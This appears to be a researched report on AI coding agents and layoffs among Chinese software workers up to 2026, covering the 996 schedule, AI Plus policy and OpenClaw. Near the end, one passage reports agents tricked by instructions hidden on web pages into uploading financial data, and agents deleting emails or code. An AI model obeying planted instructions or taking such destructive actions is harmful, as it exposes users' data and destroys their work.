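# AI and layoffs among software workers in China in 2026

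## Programming jobs in China from the 996 years to 2024

In 2026, many programmers in China lost their jobs or feared losing them as employers adopted artificial intelligence (AI) that writes code and the government pressed every industry to use it. *His boss asked if AI could replace human coders* (Chan and Fu, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a Beijing company that laid off the programmer Fei Zhaojun and about 160 colleagues two weeks after his boss asked him whether AI could soon replace people in coding jobs.

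The AI discussed in this report is based on language models. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, so it can write prose or computer code on request. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out a task of many steps by itself, using tools such as a browser, a file system or a code editor. Coding agents, which work on software, mostly date from after 2024. A token is the unit of text, often a word or part of a word, that a language model takes in or produces. Providers measure and bill usage in tokens.

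Chinese technology companies were cutting jobs well before AI programs could do a programmer's work, so any assessment of AI's effect on these jobs in 2026 has to start from those earlier cuts.

### The workforce

Press reports usually say the software industry employed 8.09 million people in 2021. *China's software industry accelerates innovation and resilience over past decade* (Yang, 2022) gives the same figure, up from 4.7 million in 2013. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué on the Fifth National Economic Census (No. 4)* (2024) reports that 11.071 million people worked for companies in software and IT services at the end of 2023, and another 2.422 million for companies in internet services. Including telecommunications and broadcasting, the sector employed 15.067 million people, 51.4% more than at the end of 2018.

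Growth explains only part of the difference between 8 million and 11 million. The industry ministry's statistics for 2021 covered just over 40,000 companies, each with revenue above 5 million yuan a year, according to Xinhua's *China's software sector revenue, profit grow in 2021* (2022). The census covered 1.377 million software and IT companies, with an average of about eight people each. If the 8.09 million refers to the ministry's larger companies, which seems likely, the two numbers describe different populations and don't show a trend. Neither is a count of programmers, because both include the sales staff and accountants of software companies and leave out programmers who work for banks or carmakers.

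The companies that dominate the news account for a small part of China's programming jobs. Alibaba runs online shopping sites from Hangzhou, Tencent owns the messaging service WeChat, ByteDance owns TikTok, Baidu runs a search engine and Meituan delivers food. These companies set the terms of employment that others copied, and they were where computer science graduates hoped to work.

Pay was the main reason. *The Average Annual Wage of Persons Employed in Urban Non-Private Units*, from the National Bureau of Statistics of China, shows that the wider sector paid nearly twice the urban average in 2021 and 2022. The bureau's *Average Annual Wages of Employees in Urban Units in 2025* shows almost the same ratio for 2025. The bureau reports wages at "non-private" employers (state bodies, foreign-invested companies and some others) separately from wages at private ones, which pay much less across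 the board.

| Year | Type of employer | Information, software and IT (yuan) | All sectors (yuan) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Non-private | 201,506 | 106,837 | 1.89 |
| 2022 | Non-private | 220,418 | 114,029 | 1.93 |
| 2024 | Non-private | 238,966 | 124,110 | 1.93 |
| 2025 | Non-private | 248,752 | 129,441 | 1.92 |
| 2024 | Private | 123,193 | 69,476 | 1.77 |
| 2025 | Private | 128,166 | 71,590 | 1.79 |

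These averages leave out gains from employee share schemes, so they understate what the best-paid staff earned. The sector's wage advantage among non-private employers had stopped growing by 2025. Wages at its non-private companies rose 9.4% in 2022, against 6.7% for all urban non-private employers, but only 4.1% in 2025, slightly below the 4.3% average. The gap was still widening slightly among private employers in 2025, when wages rose 4.0% in the sector and 3.0% across all urban private employers.

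Many of the people who write or test software for large technology companies are contractors employed by outsourcing or staffing firms. A technology company can shed contractors by ending or shrinking its order with such a firm, so it can cut a good deal of labour while its published number of employees stays the same. Reuters' *China Inc Deploys ‘Quiet’ Layoffs As AI Adoption Outpaces Job Creation* (2026) gives an example from Hangzhou, where a large internet company began letting contractors go in March 2026, according to one of the contractors.

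### 996 and the law on working hours

In return for the pay, companies expected very long hours. At many of them the standard schedule became 996, which meant working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, or 72 hours at the workplace. ByteDance used a milder version, the "big/small week", in which most staff worked a sixth day every other week.

Chinese law had never allowed this as a normal schedule. The Chongqing Human Resources and Social Security Bureau's *Working hours and overtime pay* (2023) sets out the national rules: eight hours a day, no more than 44 hours a week on average, and at least one day of rest a week. After consulting the union and the workers, an employer may ask for overtime, normally one hour a day and up to three for special reasons, but never more than 36 hours a month. Overtime earns at least 150% of normal pay on a working day, 200% on a rest day if the worker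 gets no time off instead, and 300% on a public holiday. Companies whose production requires it can apply to the labour authorities for other arrangements.

A programmer who works 60 hours a week exceeds five eight-hour days by 20 hours, and so passes the monthly overtime limit before the end of the second week.

In March 2019 a group of programmers protested against the 996 schedule by opening a page called 996.ICU on GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers share code. The name means that whoever works 996 risks ending up in an intensive care unit. The group attached the full text of the Labour Law and began to list companies that demanded the schedule. Fortune (2019) reported that by mid-April more than 211,000 users had starred the page (GitHub's form of bookmarking) and that it had become the most popular on the site.

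The protesters cared about pay as much as health. The South China Morning Post's *‘Developers’ lives matter’* quotes their calculation that the law entitled someone on 996 to 2.275 times base salary, which companies rarely paid. The legal rates give roughly similar results. Working ten hours a day for six days, with the sixth counted as a rest day, earns 1.875 times the pay for a 40-hour week, and working twelve hours a day earns 2.35 times.

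The founders of the largest companies defended the schedule. Jack Ma of Alibaba called it "a blessing", and Richard Liu of the online retailer JD.com said that people who refused it were not his brothers. Browsers made by Alibaba, Tencent, Qihoo 360 and Xiaomi blocked the protest page on GitHub. Li (2019), in *How Chinese tech workers are organizing the online #996 labor movement*, notes that the rest of GitHub stayed open and calls the blocking half-hearted.

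Two years later, on 26 August 2021, the Supreme People's Court and the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security stated that 996 was illegal and published ten model cases on overtime. In one, a courier firm had written 996 into its rules and dismissed a worker who refused it. A labour arbitration commission found the schedule unlawful and ordered the firm to pay the worker 8,000 yuan (about $1,234 at the time), the South China Morning Post reported. Bloomberg's *China’s Top Court Says Excessive ‘996’ Work Culture Is Illegal* (2021) describes another case, in which a technology company had asked its staff to sign agreements about overtime.

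L&E Global's *China* (2021), a note from an alliance of employment law firms, explains the rules behind the cases. Staff may refuse overtime beyond the legal maximum. A worker's written promise to give up overtime pay is void, even if made in advance. An employer cannot deny that overtime took place just because the worker didn't get it approved under company procedure, a rule that can help workers in offices where staying late was the custom.

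The statement changed less than the headlines suggested, because the limits on hours were already in the law. Model cases are edited summaries for tribunals to consult. They do not bind courts, but the two institutions told arbitrators and judges to refer to them. *The 996 typical cases* (2021), from the legal blog Supreme People's Court Monitor, predicted that the cases would make decisions more uniform and push employers to rewrite their staff handbooks, but would not end overwork. In practice the statement helped workers who brought a claim. They had a clearer standard to cite, and companies that relied on waivers or their own approval forms had a weaker defence. Workers who wanted to keep their jobs, and who competed with colleagues willing to stay until nine, were in much the same position as before. How far actual hours fell is harder to establish.

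### The age of 35 and the word youhua

Many programmers believed that a career at a large technology company ended at around 35, though no law sets such a limit. The 996 schedule was a large part of the reason, since a 25-year-old with no children can work twelve hours a day far more easily than a 38-year-old parent can. Older programmers also cost more, and a manager who doubts that ten years of experience are worth the difference will prefer a recent graduate.

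The usual way out was promotion to management, which also paid more. At the sector's larger companies, managers earned an average of 472,496 yuan in 2025 and professional and technical employees 275,504, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China. But a company needs far fewer managers than programmers, so most people who reached their mid-thirties without a team to lead were competing with applicants ten years younger on salary and stamina.

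Solid data on the age-35 barrier are scarce. *AI disruption leaves China’s software workers facing layoffs, job insecurity* (2026), the Indian news agency IANS's summary of a *Daily Mirror* analysis, describes employees in their 30s and 40s as particularly vulnerable when companies want to lower costs. It gives the example of a 45-year-old whom Alibaba dismissed after 22 years, so some people stayed well past 35. That age is best understood as the point from which programmers expected to be the next to lose their jobs, when many had a mortgage and children at school.

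Chinese companies refer to layoffs as *youhua*, "optimisation", often alongside phrases such as "organisational restructuring". *For China's tech workers, AI 'optimisation' sounds like 'unemployment'* (Chen, 2026) reports that workers had feared the word for years before AI became a factor. The euphemism suits employers that want to avoid announcing mass dismissals, because any reorganisation can count as an optimisation, including one that removes a few people at a time. It also makes the causes of job losses hard to trace, since workers who have gone through an optimisation often know little more than that the company wanted fewer people in their team. According to Chen, workers used to worry about performance, but in 2026 the worry shifted to whether AI could do their jobs.

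### Layoffs before AI

Large job cuts were already in the news in the spring of the 996.ICU protest. That April, Fortune (2019) reported that the ride-hailing company Didi Chuxing was considering cutting 15% of its staff, Tencent planned to remove 10% of its managers, and JD.com was about to lay off 8% of its workforce, some 12,000 people. These were reports of plans, and JD.com's total would have included many people who were not programmers. The plans came years before any AI agent, and they help explain the protest. Quartz wrote at the time that technology workers had been among the most privileged in the country and had accepted the long hours in return. Anger surfaced when the economy slowed and their jobs no longer looked safe.

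From late 2020 through 2021, regulators then moved against the internet platforms over monopoly, data handling and, in the case of online tutoring, the business model. The ruling on 996 came in the same period, and White (2021), in the *Financial Times*, described it as the latest blow to the technology sector. The effect on programmers was mixed, because the state took their side on hours while restraining the companies that paid them.

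The effect on business took time to appear. In 2021, the larger internet companies' revenue still grew 21.2% and their operating profit 13.3%, according to *2021年互联网和相关服务业运行情况* (2022), a bulletin from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). The related software industry weakened in early 2022. MIIT's *1—2月份我国软件业务收入同比增长11.6%* (2022) reports that software revenue rose 11.6% year on year in January and February, compared with 17.7% in 2021, and that profit fell 7.6%.

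By 2024 the internet companies had stopped growing. Their revenue fell 0.1% to 1.8 trillion yuan and their profit fell 6.4%, according to MIIT's *2024年我国规上互联网企业完成业务收入18049亿元* (2025). Spending on research and development, which pays for many programmers, still rose, but only by 2.8%. Companies that had hired for growth of 20% a year now had teams building products for a market that had stopped growing, which was reason enough to lay people off.

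Weak consumer demand was a large part of the trouble. Platforms earn money from advertising and from commissions on what people buy, so they suffer quickly when households spend less. Chan and Fu write that in 2026 a long housing slump had reduced household wealth, and people were reluctant to spend partly because they feared for their jobs. Layoffs can add to that fear, so some of the weakness in demand may have come from the labour market. The effects of regulation and weak demand are hard to separate using the available figures. Revenue grew fast in the year the regulators were most active, which suggests that demand was the longer-lasting problem, but rules that discouraged new ventures could also have taken time to affect revenue.

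The slump affected some kinds of software work more than others. Revenue in the software industry, much of which sells to businesses and government, grew 10% in 2024 to 13.7 trillion yuan, according to the Chinese technology news site ijiwei. A programmer who lost a job at a shopping or delivery platform could in principle move to a company that wrote software for factories or hospitals, though usually for less money and prestige.

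However, revenue growth no longer brought many new jobs. The same ministry data show that about 20.6 million people worked directly in China's digital industries in 2024, a broad category that includes electronics factories. That number was almost unchanged from the year before, although revenue rose 5.5% and profit 3.5%. Revenue had also grown faster than employment over a longer period. According to census figures from the National Bureau of Statistics of China, revenue in information, software and IT services rose 117% between 2018 and 2023, while employment rose 51.4%, so revenue per worker grew by about 43% before adjusting for inflation. Companies in this sector were already earning more per worker before coding agents came into wide use, so a technology company's revenue growth without hiring in 2026 does not by itself show that it has replaced its programmers with AI.

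## The AI Plus programme and the first official worry about jobs, 2024 to March 2026

Chinese AI policy experts ranked job losses much higher among their worries about AI in early 2026 than in early 2024, according to Matt Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*. Sheehan studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. He sometimes asks about 12 people who inform government regulation and company policy in China to rank seven AI risks by how much each one worries them over the coming decade. They ranked AI's effect on jobs sixth in early 2024. In early 2026 they ranked it second, almost level with misinformation and far ahead of everything else.

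A sample this small proves very little by itself, because a risk can move several places if three or four people change their minds or different people attend. Sheehan calls the surveys "very unscientific", acknowledges selection bias and says the participants may not have ranked the risks by their real beliefs. The surveys also can't show what caused the change, since a lot happened in the two years between them.

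They do fit a change in official language over the same period. The 2024 version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which sets out official thinking on AI risks, mentioned only that AI was "transforming traditional views on employment". The September 2025 version predicted "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor".

### Why officials were not worried at first

Sheehan attributes the early calm among senior officials to the history they have lived through. The average high-level Communist Party leader is about 60 and has seen almost constant upheaval since the 1980s. China's cities gained 600 million residents between 1985 and 2020, and state-owned companies laid off 25 million workers from 1998 to 2001 alone. Yet GDP per person was 25 times higher in 2020 than in 1980, and most people ended up in much better jobs. Officials concluded that as long as the economy grew,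 most people who lost their jobs would end up better off. Sheehan guesses that they looked at forecasts of AI's effect on productivity and expected the same to happen again.

This account plausibly explains why officials felt confident, but Sheehan himself notes that the north-east, where many older state workers lost their jobs in the reforms of the 1990s, has still not fully recovered. Conditions had also changed by 2024. Sheehan writes that after the Covid lockdowns ended in late 2022, the promised recovery never fully reached ordinary wage earners. Young people struggled to find work, and employers cut pay and stopped promoting people. A programmer who lost a job in that market had much less reason to expect a better one.

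China's ageing population gave officials another reason to welcome automation. Scanlon (2026) explains in *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* that policymakers see the rapid spread of AI as essential to growth because the working-age population is shrinking. The argument works better over decades than over a year or two, because a shortage of workers in 2040 does not help someone who loses a job in 2026. Tang Yao, an economist at Peking University, made a similar point about driverless taxis in a Reuters report, *China's drivers fret as robotaxis pick up pace* (Wu and Wang, 2024). He said that new jobs had to appear about as fast as old ones disappeared, and that China didn't need to go at full speed because it was already at the forefront.

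### The robotaxi dispute in Wuhan

The first large public argument in China about AI taking jobs was about driverless taxis, or robotaxis. Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, had its biggest operation in Wuhan, a city of about 14 million people in central China. The city gave Baidu permission in 2022 to run cars without a safety driver. By July 2024 the service had 400 cars there, according to the city transport bureau figure in Sixth Tone's *Baidu's Mass Robotaxi Rollout Stirs Heated Debate in China*. Bloomberg's *China's gig workers stress over their incomes as Baidu's robotaxi fleet hits the streets* (2024) gives a figure of more than 500. Baidu planned to have 1,000 by the end of the year. It also discounted fares heavily, so that a ten-kilometre trip cost between 4 and 16 yuan, compared with 18 to 30 yuan in an ordinary ride-hailing car.

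On 20 June 2024 a local taxi company, Wuhan Jianshe Automotive Passenger Transportation, sent the authorities a letter of complaint. Four of its 159 taxis had stopped operating since April because of falling income, according to the Bangkok Post's *Baidu robotaxis draw complaints from human drivers*. The company called for tighter limits on where robotaxis could operate and wrote that technology in practice "makes the lower class hungry". Sheehan notes that more of the letter dealt with damage from ride-hailing apps. The passages on robotaxis were the ones that spread online.

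The argument became national in July, after an Apollo Go car hit someone in a minor accident in Wuhan. Wu and Wang report that discussion of job losses then rose to the top of social media searches, and users posted hashtags about whether driverless cars were stealing taxi drivers' livelihoods. The transport bureau replied that the local taxi trade was "relatively stable".

The number of robotaxis fits the bureau's account better than the hashtags. Local authorities said a ride-hailing driver in Wuhan completed 13.2 orders a day on average and a robotaxi up to 20. At that maximum rate, 400 robotaxis would make 8,000 trips a day, about as many as 600 ride-hailing drivers. Wuhan had an estimated 24,000 taxi drivers, not counting ride-hailing drivers. Competition among human drivers probably reduced incomes more than robotaxis did. The number of registered ride-hailing drivers in China had risen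 from 4.4 million to 7 million in two years, and in May the Wuhan authorities had warned that the trade was becoming oversaturated.

The average could still hide losses in some districts. Drivers told the Chinese news service CLS that passengers had become hard to find where Baidu deployed many cars, according to TechNode's *Baidu shares surge on growth prospects of robotaxi business* (2024). Many drivers also had few other options. Liu Yi, a 36-year-old who spoke to Reuters, had started driving that year because construction work had slowed.

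Sheehan first heard a more dramatic version of the story, in which taxi drivers organised a "strike" by repeatedly hailing robotaxis and cancelling at the last minute until the system was effectively paralysed. He searched online and found no record of it. He thinks it may have been a rumour or a misunderstanding, or that censors may have removed the discussion, although he considers such thorough removal unusual.

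Bloomberg and Reuters reported from Wuhan that summer, and neither mentioned a strike. If drivers had paralysed a service with hundreds of cars, some passengers would probably have told these reporters about it. A small or brief action is harder to rule out. People in Wuhan also had reason to be careful about what they posted, because Baidu said in May that it had reported several cases of misinformation about Apollo Go to the police, who arrested more than ten suspects. Bloomberg wrote in 2026 that residents had "protested", but it didn't describe what they did, and the word could refer to the letter and the online complaints.

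The official response is better documented. To calm public feeling, regulators stopped approving new robotaxis for several months in late 2024 and resumed in early 2025, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), which carries the Bloomberg report. Scanlon adds that the freeze also kept Apollo Go from expanding into more cities. (A second suspension, in 2026, had a different cause: more than 100 of Baidu's cars had stalled in Wuhan's streets.)

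Several influential people in Chinese AI policy independently told Sheehan that the Wuhan dispute made officials take job losses seriously. He thinks that effect is out of proportion to a short argument on social media, which is partly why he gives the strike story some credence. The Party pays close attention to collective action, especially over economic harm. But the reaction can be explained without a strike. Ride-hailing had become a last resort for people who had lost other work, so a threat to it endangered work that many households relied on in a bad year.

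Regulators could slow the spread of robotaxis because each new fleet needs a permit. Scanlon heard in Beijing in November 2025 that government pressure had similarly led Meituan to limit its delivery robots. Officials had no such control over office software. A company doesn't need a licence to give its programmers a coding agent, and the change isn't visible from the street.

### What the AI Plus opinions contain

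A year after the Wuhan dispute, the government committed to spreading AI much further through a programme called AI Plus. The State Council, China's cabinet, set out the programme in a set of "opinions", a document that directs ministries and local governments. It issued the document on 21 August 2025 and published it five days later. The programme covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation.

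The programme's best-known targets are in the State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), which call for the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart terminals and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The *Opinions* also call for China to have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society" by 2035. The quoted wording is from the English translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

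The State Council's 70% target is vaguer and easier to reach than 70% AI adoption across key sectors, which is how commentators such as Scanlon often describe it. The State Council didn't specify whether the percentage refers to people, companies or devices, and it didn't require 70% of companies to hand work over to agents. Its examples of smart terminals include AI-powered phones and computers, connected cars, robots, home appliances and wearable devices, so households that replace their old phones could bring the country much closer to the target without any effect on employment.

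Adoption figures need similar caution. In October 2026, Xinhua's *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances* (2026) put the AI adoption rate in key industries above 80%, but did not define adoption. Surveys of this kind often count any company that uses AI for at least one purpose, so a factory with a chatbot on its customer service page counts the same as a software company whose agents write most of its code. Such a figure roughly indicates how widely AI has spread, but does not show how much labour it has replaced.

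The parts of the opinions most relevant to programmers contain no figures. In the passage on services, the State Council called for the widespread use of agents in a list of sectors that begins with software and includes finance, law and logistics. It wanted software and information service companies to build AI into their operations and restructure their products around it. It also encouraged companies in every industry to make AI part of their strategy, organisational structure and business processes. This gave managers already looking for savings official support for reorganising programming teams around the new tools.

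A passage on work in the section on livelihoods has a different emphasis. In it, the State Council wanted agents used in jobs that employers struggle to fill and in dangerous environments. By 2025, after several years of layoffs, programming hardly fit either description. The State Council didn't explain in the opinions how the two passages fit together, so a local official or company could follow whichever suited them.

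The State Council planned to reach the targets mostly through financial measures. It promised more fiscal support for AI, more long-term "patient" capital and greater use of government procurement, but gave no sums. It also called for better ways to evaluate AI investments by state-owned capital and manage their risks, and separately for more tolerance of failed trials of AI applications. Rules like these matter because people who manage public money in any country tend to avoid projects that could bring them blame.

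The plan also promoted cheap technology. Anyone can download, run and modify open-source models, so a small company can adopt AI without paying a large provider for every use. The State Council supported open-source communities and encouraged universities to give students course credit for contributing to open-source projects. It also called for affordable computing power, shared national sites for testing applications, and companies that sell "Agent as a Service", meaning ready-made agents that customers use online.

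Local governments then had to write their own plans to carry out the opinions, and some set higher targets. The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025), an action plan issued that December, aims for a penetration rate above 70% in 2026, a year ahead of the national target, and above 80% in 2027, ten points higher than the national target for that year.

The opinions set no penalty for companies that ignore AI. Employers faced indirect pressure from officials with targets to meet, and from the programme's money and public contracts. It's therefore difficult to attribute any particular layoff to AI Plus. The programme made adopting AI cheaper and more respectable, but companies also had their own reasons to cut costs.

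### Assessing the risk to jobs

The opinions also contain a short passage on the danger to employment, which English translations render differently. Sheehan translates its first clause as "Strengthen employment risk assessments related to AI applications", while the Georgetown translation has "Strengthen the application of AI in employment risk assessment". Under Sheehan's version, officials are to study what AI does to jobs, whereas under Georgetown's they are to use AI to study risks to jobs from any cause.

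The Chinese phrase is a string of nouns, roughly "AI application employment risk assessment", and can grammatically be read either way. Later documents support Sheehan's reading. Hunan province's plan for carrying out AI Plus, published in October 2025, called for assessments of the employment risks of AI applications, according to Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI*. Sheehan's reading also fits the rest of the passage better, since the State Council next called for reducing the impact on employment by steering innovation towards areas that create jobs.

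A couple of months after the opinions appeared, the standards group that covers AI's social effects completed a national standard with guidance on assessing how generative AI applications affect employment. Sheehan had at first assumed that these assessments would never happen. Generative AI includes systems that write code, so the standard covers the tools programmers were starting to use. The guidance is very general, and companies don't have to follow it.

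Voluntary guidance can develop into a binding rule. Sheehan compares it with China's requirement to label AI-generated content, which first appeared in a 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms. Regulators hardly enforced the requirement at first, then made it more precise over several rounds, and settled the details only in autumn 2025. If employment assessments took as long, detailed, compulsory rules would arrive in about 2029, long after the 2027 adoption target.

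Chinese proposals for such assessments fall into two types. One is a national monitoring system that would track the effects of AI by region, industry and occupation and give early warnings. Gong Piming, a researcher at a think tank under the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, proposed it in the newspaper *Study Times* in November 2025. Gong listed software engineers among the first to be affected, alongside assembly-line workers, customer service staff, clerical assistants and junior accountants. He wrote that systems for monitoring and assessing these risks were not yet well established.

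Caixin Global's *How AI is rewiring white collar work in China* (2026) describes a proposal by Ma Yide, a lawmaker, for large companies to assess and report which roles AI affected and how they planned to retrain the people in them. The process would be similar to an environmental review.

The difference matters for programmers. A national monitoring system mostly detects job losses once they show up in statistics, and would still have to separate the effects of AI from weak demand and other causes. A company's own report could identify the jobs at risk before anyone lost them. It would also record the employer's reasons, which the usual term *youhua* ("optimisation") does not. But the company would be reporting on itself, and one that planned to cut jobs would have good reason to describe AI as a tool for helping its staff. Progress on either type was slow. In October 2026, 14 months after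 AI Plus, the government was still calling for a mechanism to assess employment risks, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026).

### Warnings from employers and the first promises

Some of the pressure for a response came from business. In March 2025 Liu Qingfeng, the founder of the AI company iFlytek and a delegate to China's parliament, called for a special insurance programme for people who lost their jobs to AI. Scanlon reports that another proposal at that year's parliamentary session combined tax incentives, wage subsidies and retraining with possible limits on automation in certain jobs.

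Semafor, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that some of China's largest employers also privately warned a vice premier in 2025 about AI's potential impact on their workforces, and that he was "shaken". The vice premier was probably He Lifeng, who had led the NDRC until 2023. Sheehan separately heard a rumour that He Lifeng had become personally worried about AI and employment and had commissioned a study, but knows of no results.

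If the Journal's account is right, it is better evidence of official concern than Sheehan's surveys are, because it involves one of the government's most senior officials and companies that know their own plans. It is weaker evidence about jobs, because the employers were describing what AI might do, and such forecasts can be wrong or come true much more slowly than expected. The employers may also have wanted to prepare the government for any job cuts of their own.

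The State Council had put the NDRC, He's old agency, in charge of coordinating AI Plus, but the NDRC was also responsible for the wider economy and so had to worry about unemployment. In October 2025, two months after the opinions appeared, the Party's Central Committee called for better assessment of effects on employment and for early-warning systems, according to Gong. It referred to the effects of "new technologies" in general.

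On 27 January 2026, the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security made the first promise of a policy specifically about AI and jobs. It said at a press briefing that it would publish a document on responding to AI's impact and promoting employment. It also promised support for key industries and more help for university graduates and other young jobseekers, according to Xinhua's *China to Unveil Policy to Address AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026). The ministry did not say what the document would require of employers. Two months later, Sheehan wrote that nothing concrete had yet emerged.

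At the annual session of parliament in March 2026, officials talked mostly about the jobs AI would create. The Reuters report *China pins hopes on society-wide AI push to add jobs, rejuvenate economy* (Chen, 2026) describes policymakers and executives playing down fears about employment and presenting AI as an answer to an ageing workforce and slower growth. In its annual work report, the government promised more effective measures to promote employment while adapting to AI.

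The 15th Five-Year Plan, also from that March, covers 2026 to 2030 and includes a brief passage on the risk. In Sheehan's translation, the government promises to "comprehensively address" the effect on employment of changes in the external environment and of "new technologies such as artificial intelligence", and to set up a system to evaluate "high-quality and full employment". The wording is close to the Central Committee's from October, but it now mentions AI by name. The passage includes no limit on layoffs and no commitment of money for people who lose their jobs.

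## How AI agents changed programming work in early 2026

In 2024 most AI coding tools suggested the next few lines while a person typed. By early 2026 a programmer could describe a task, leave an agent to work on it and come back to finished code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks this shift at an unnamed software company with several hundred engineers. AI wrote almost none of the company's code changes before mid-2025 and about 90% of them by April 2026. The share rose fastest after November 2025, when the American company Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.5.

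TMTPost's *阿里距离AI Coding两连冠只差5个月* describes a similar change in the Chinese market. In 2025 companies competed on code completion, and in 2026 they competed on whether an agent could finish a project and run its tests.

### How a coding agent handles a request

Suppose an online shop charges customers twice for delivery if they change their address. A programmer describes the fault to a coding agent and gives it access to the repository, which holds the shop's code and the history of every change.

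The agent starts by searching the repository for the code that calculates delivery charges, then opens those files and follows references to related ones. It searches first because a language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and the company that He and colleagues studied had about 6.5 million lines of code. The agent then writes a short plan of which files to change, and edits them.

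Next the agent runs the tests, which are small programs that check whether the software still gives the right results. If a test fails, the error message goes back to the model, which proposes another edit. The agent repeats this until the tests pass or it gives up. It then submits the change as a pull request, a proposal to change the shared code. A colleague reads the proposal and either merges it (accepts it into the shared code) or sends it back.

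Agents differ from code completion mainly in that they repeatedly test and correct their code, whereas programmers using code completion had to run the code and find the errors themselves. Companies advertised this ability before it worked well. Alibaba's cloud unit said in September 2024 that its assistant Tongyi Lingma could already go from understanding requirements to fixing bugs and testing (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *How AI Is Reshaping China's Programming Landscape*). In the same article, the engineer who led Baidu's rival tool considered full delivery by AI out of reach.

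In 2026, people still often had to step in while an agent was working. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) quotes a senior developer at Microsoft who often needed five to ten prompts to clarify a coding assignment and several more to report errors. Each round lasted 10 to 15 minutes, so one assignment could easily take two hours. The developer still found the agent useful, because they could attend meetings or review other people's code during each round.

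### The tools Chinese companies use

The large Chinese technology companies all make their own coding tools. Alibaba has Qoder, ByteDance has TRAE, Tencent has CodeBuddy and Baidu has Comate. Chinese companies also publish many of the open (or "open-weight") language models that such tools need, including Alibaba's Qwen. Gordon (2026) reports in *'Raise a lobster'* that nearly every major Chinese AI laboratory updated its open models in early 2026. The new versions included Moonshot's Kimi 2.5, MiniMax's M2.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5. A consultant told Gordon that open models might lag slightly behind the best ones but were often "good enough and cheap", although users still have to pay for the processors that run them.

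The research firm IDC put Qoder's share of the Chinese market for AI coding tools at 47.6% in 2025, compared with 6.9% for CodeBuddy and 6.0% for Comate. TMTPost points out that IDC counted only separate subscription fees, which came to 399 million yuan for the whole market. The ranking left out tools that companies built for their own staff, tools bundled with cloud services and direct payments for models. Most providers were also still giving their tools away in 2025 and began charging properly in the first half of 2026.

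Some Chinese programmers also used American tools. On 3 July 2026 Alibaba told its employees to stop using all Anthropic products at work from 10 July, including the coding agent Claude Code, and recommended Qoder instead.

Alibaba Cloud said in April 2024 that it expected AI to write 20% of its code, and Baidu said that July that AI wrote 30% of its code. AAP's *Tencent Cloud at Davos*, a company press release from January 2026, states that more than 12,000 Tencent engineers used CodeBuddy, which helped generate over half of all new code. BestHub's *How AI is Reshaping Software Engineering* summarises an industry survey in which the average "adoption" of AI-generated code reached 42.61% in 2025. "Adoption" could mean the share of code that AI wrote or the share of AI suggestions that programmers kept.

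These companies sell coding tools, so they benefit from high figures. A share of code is also a poor guide to a share of labour, because the lines that AI writes most readily are often the ones that took people the least thought. For example, Tencent said in May 2025 that CodeBuddy reduced coding time by 40%, according to Yicai Global's *China's Tencent Mulls Workflow Changes As 85% of Its Programmers Use CodeBuddy*. The press release eight months later gave the saving as "more than 40%". The reported saving had hardly changed, although agents had improved a great deal in between.

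The highest figures come from new products. Tencent says CodeBuddy generated 90% of the code for its own command-line version, and Baidu's coding agent Miaoda reportedly generates about 90% of its own code, according to TechNode (2026). Their developers know best how to use these tools and don't have to work around old code.

### OpenClaw and the written workflow

OpenClaw brought agents to people outside software teams. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger built it and released it on GitHub in November 2025, though some reports call it Chinese. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, later hired him. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer and relies on a language model that the user chooses from an AI company. It gives the model instructions for dividing a goal into smaller tasks, connects it to email, calendars and other software, and keeps a record of what the agent has done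 so far.

OpenClaw spread quickly in China in March 2026. Gordon describes nearly 1,000 people queuing outside Tencent's Shenzhen headquarters on a Friday afternoon to have the company's engineers install it on their laptops. Users called this "raising a lobster", after OpenClaw's logo. Other engineers charged 500 yuan to install the program at customers' homes, and charged a fee to remove it if customers changed their minds. Tencent, Moonshot and MiniMax soon had their own versions. Shenzhen's Longgang district offered up to 10 million yuan to "one-person companies", and the city of Wuxi offered up to 5 million for OpenClaw projects in robotics and industry.

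Problems appeared almost at once. Strangers could trick an agent into uploading financial data by hiding instructions on a web page, and some agents deleted emails or code. The authorities warned government agencies and state-owned companies against installing OpenClaw on work devices. The Wire China's *How the OpenClaw Frenzy Is Testing China's AI Commitment* (2026) reports that complaints from "lobster victims" pushed regulators to act. Use of office agents kept growing anyway. By November, Tencent's WorkBuddy had more than 10 million daily users and ByteDance's Doubao Work more than 8 million, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent, ByteDance Tout AI Office App Gains as User Numbers Surge* (2026).

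Before an agent can take over a routine job, someone has to write down how to do it. Reuters' *OpenClaw Craze Turns Ordinary Chinese into 'Lobster' Farmers* (2026) describes a retired electronics worker who hoped his agent would organise what he knew about his industry. An employee who does the same may become easier to replace. For example, a programmer who releases a new version of an app every Thursday knows which tests fail for harmless reasons, who has to approve a change to the database and what to check afterwards. While nobody else knows these things, replacing the programmer takes weeks of handover. Once they are in an agent's instructions, a colleague can run the next release, or the agent can do most of it alone.

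Caixin Global reported the case of Wu Qiong (a pseudonym), who analysed data on customers' token use at a web development company. Her boss asked her to automate her reports with AI, and she did it so well that they were produced without her. In April the company laid her off with the rest of her 50-person department. Her work could clearly be handed to AI, but that may not be why she lost her job. The company was losing money on its move into AI and, by her estimate, dismissed more than 60% of its staff.

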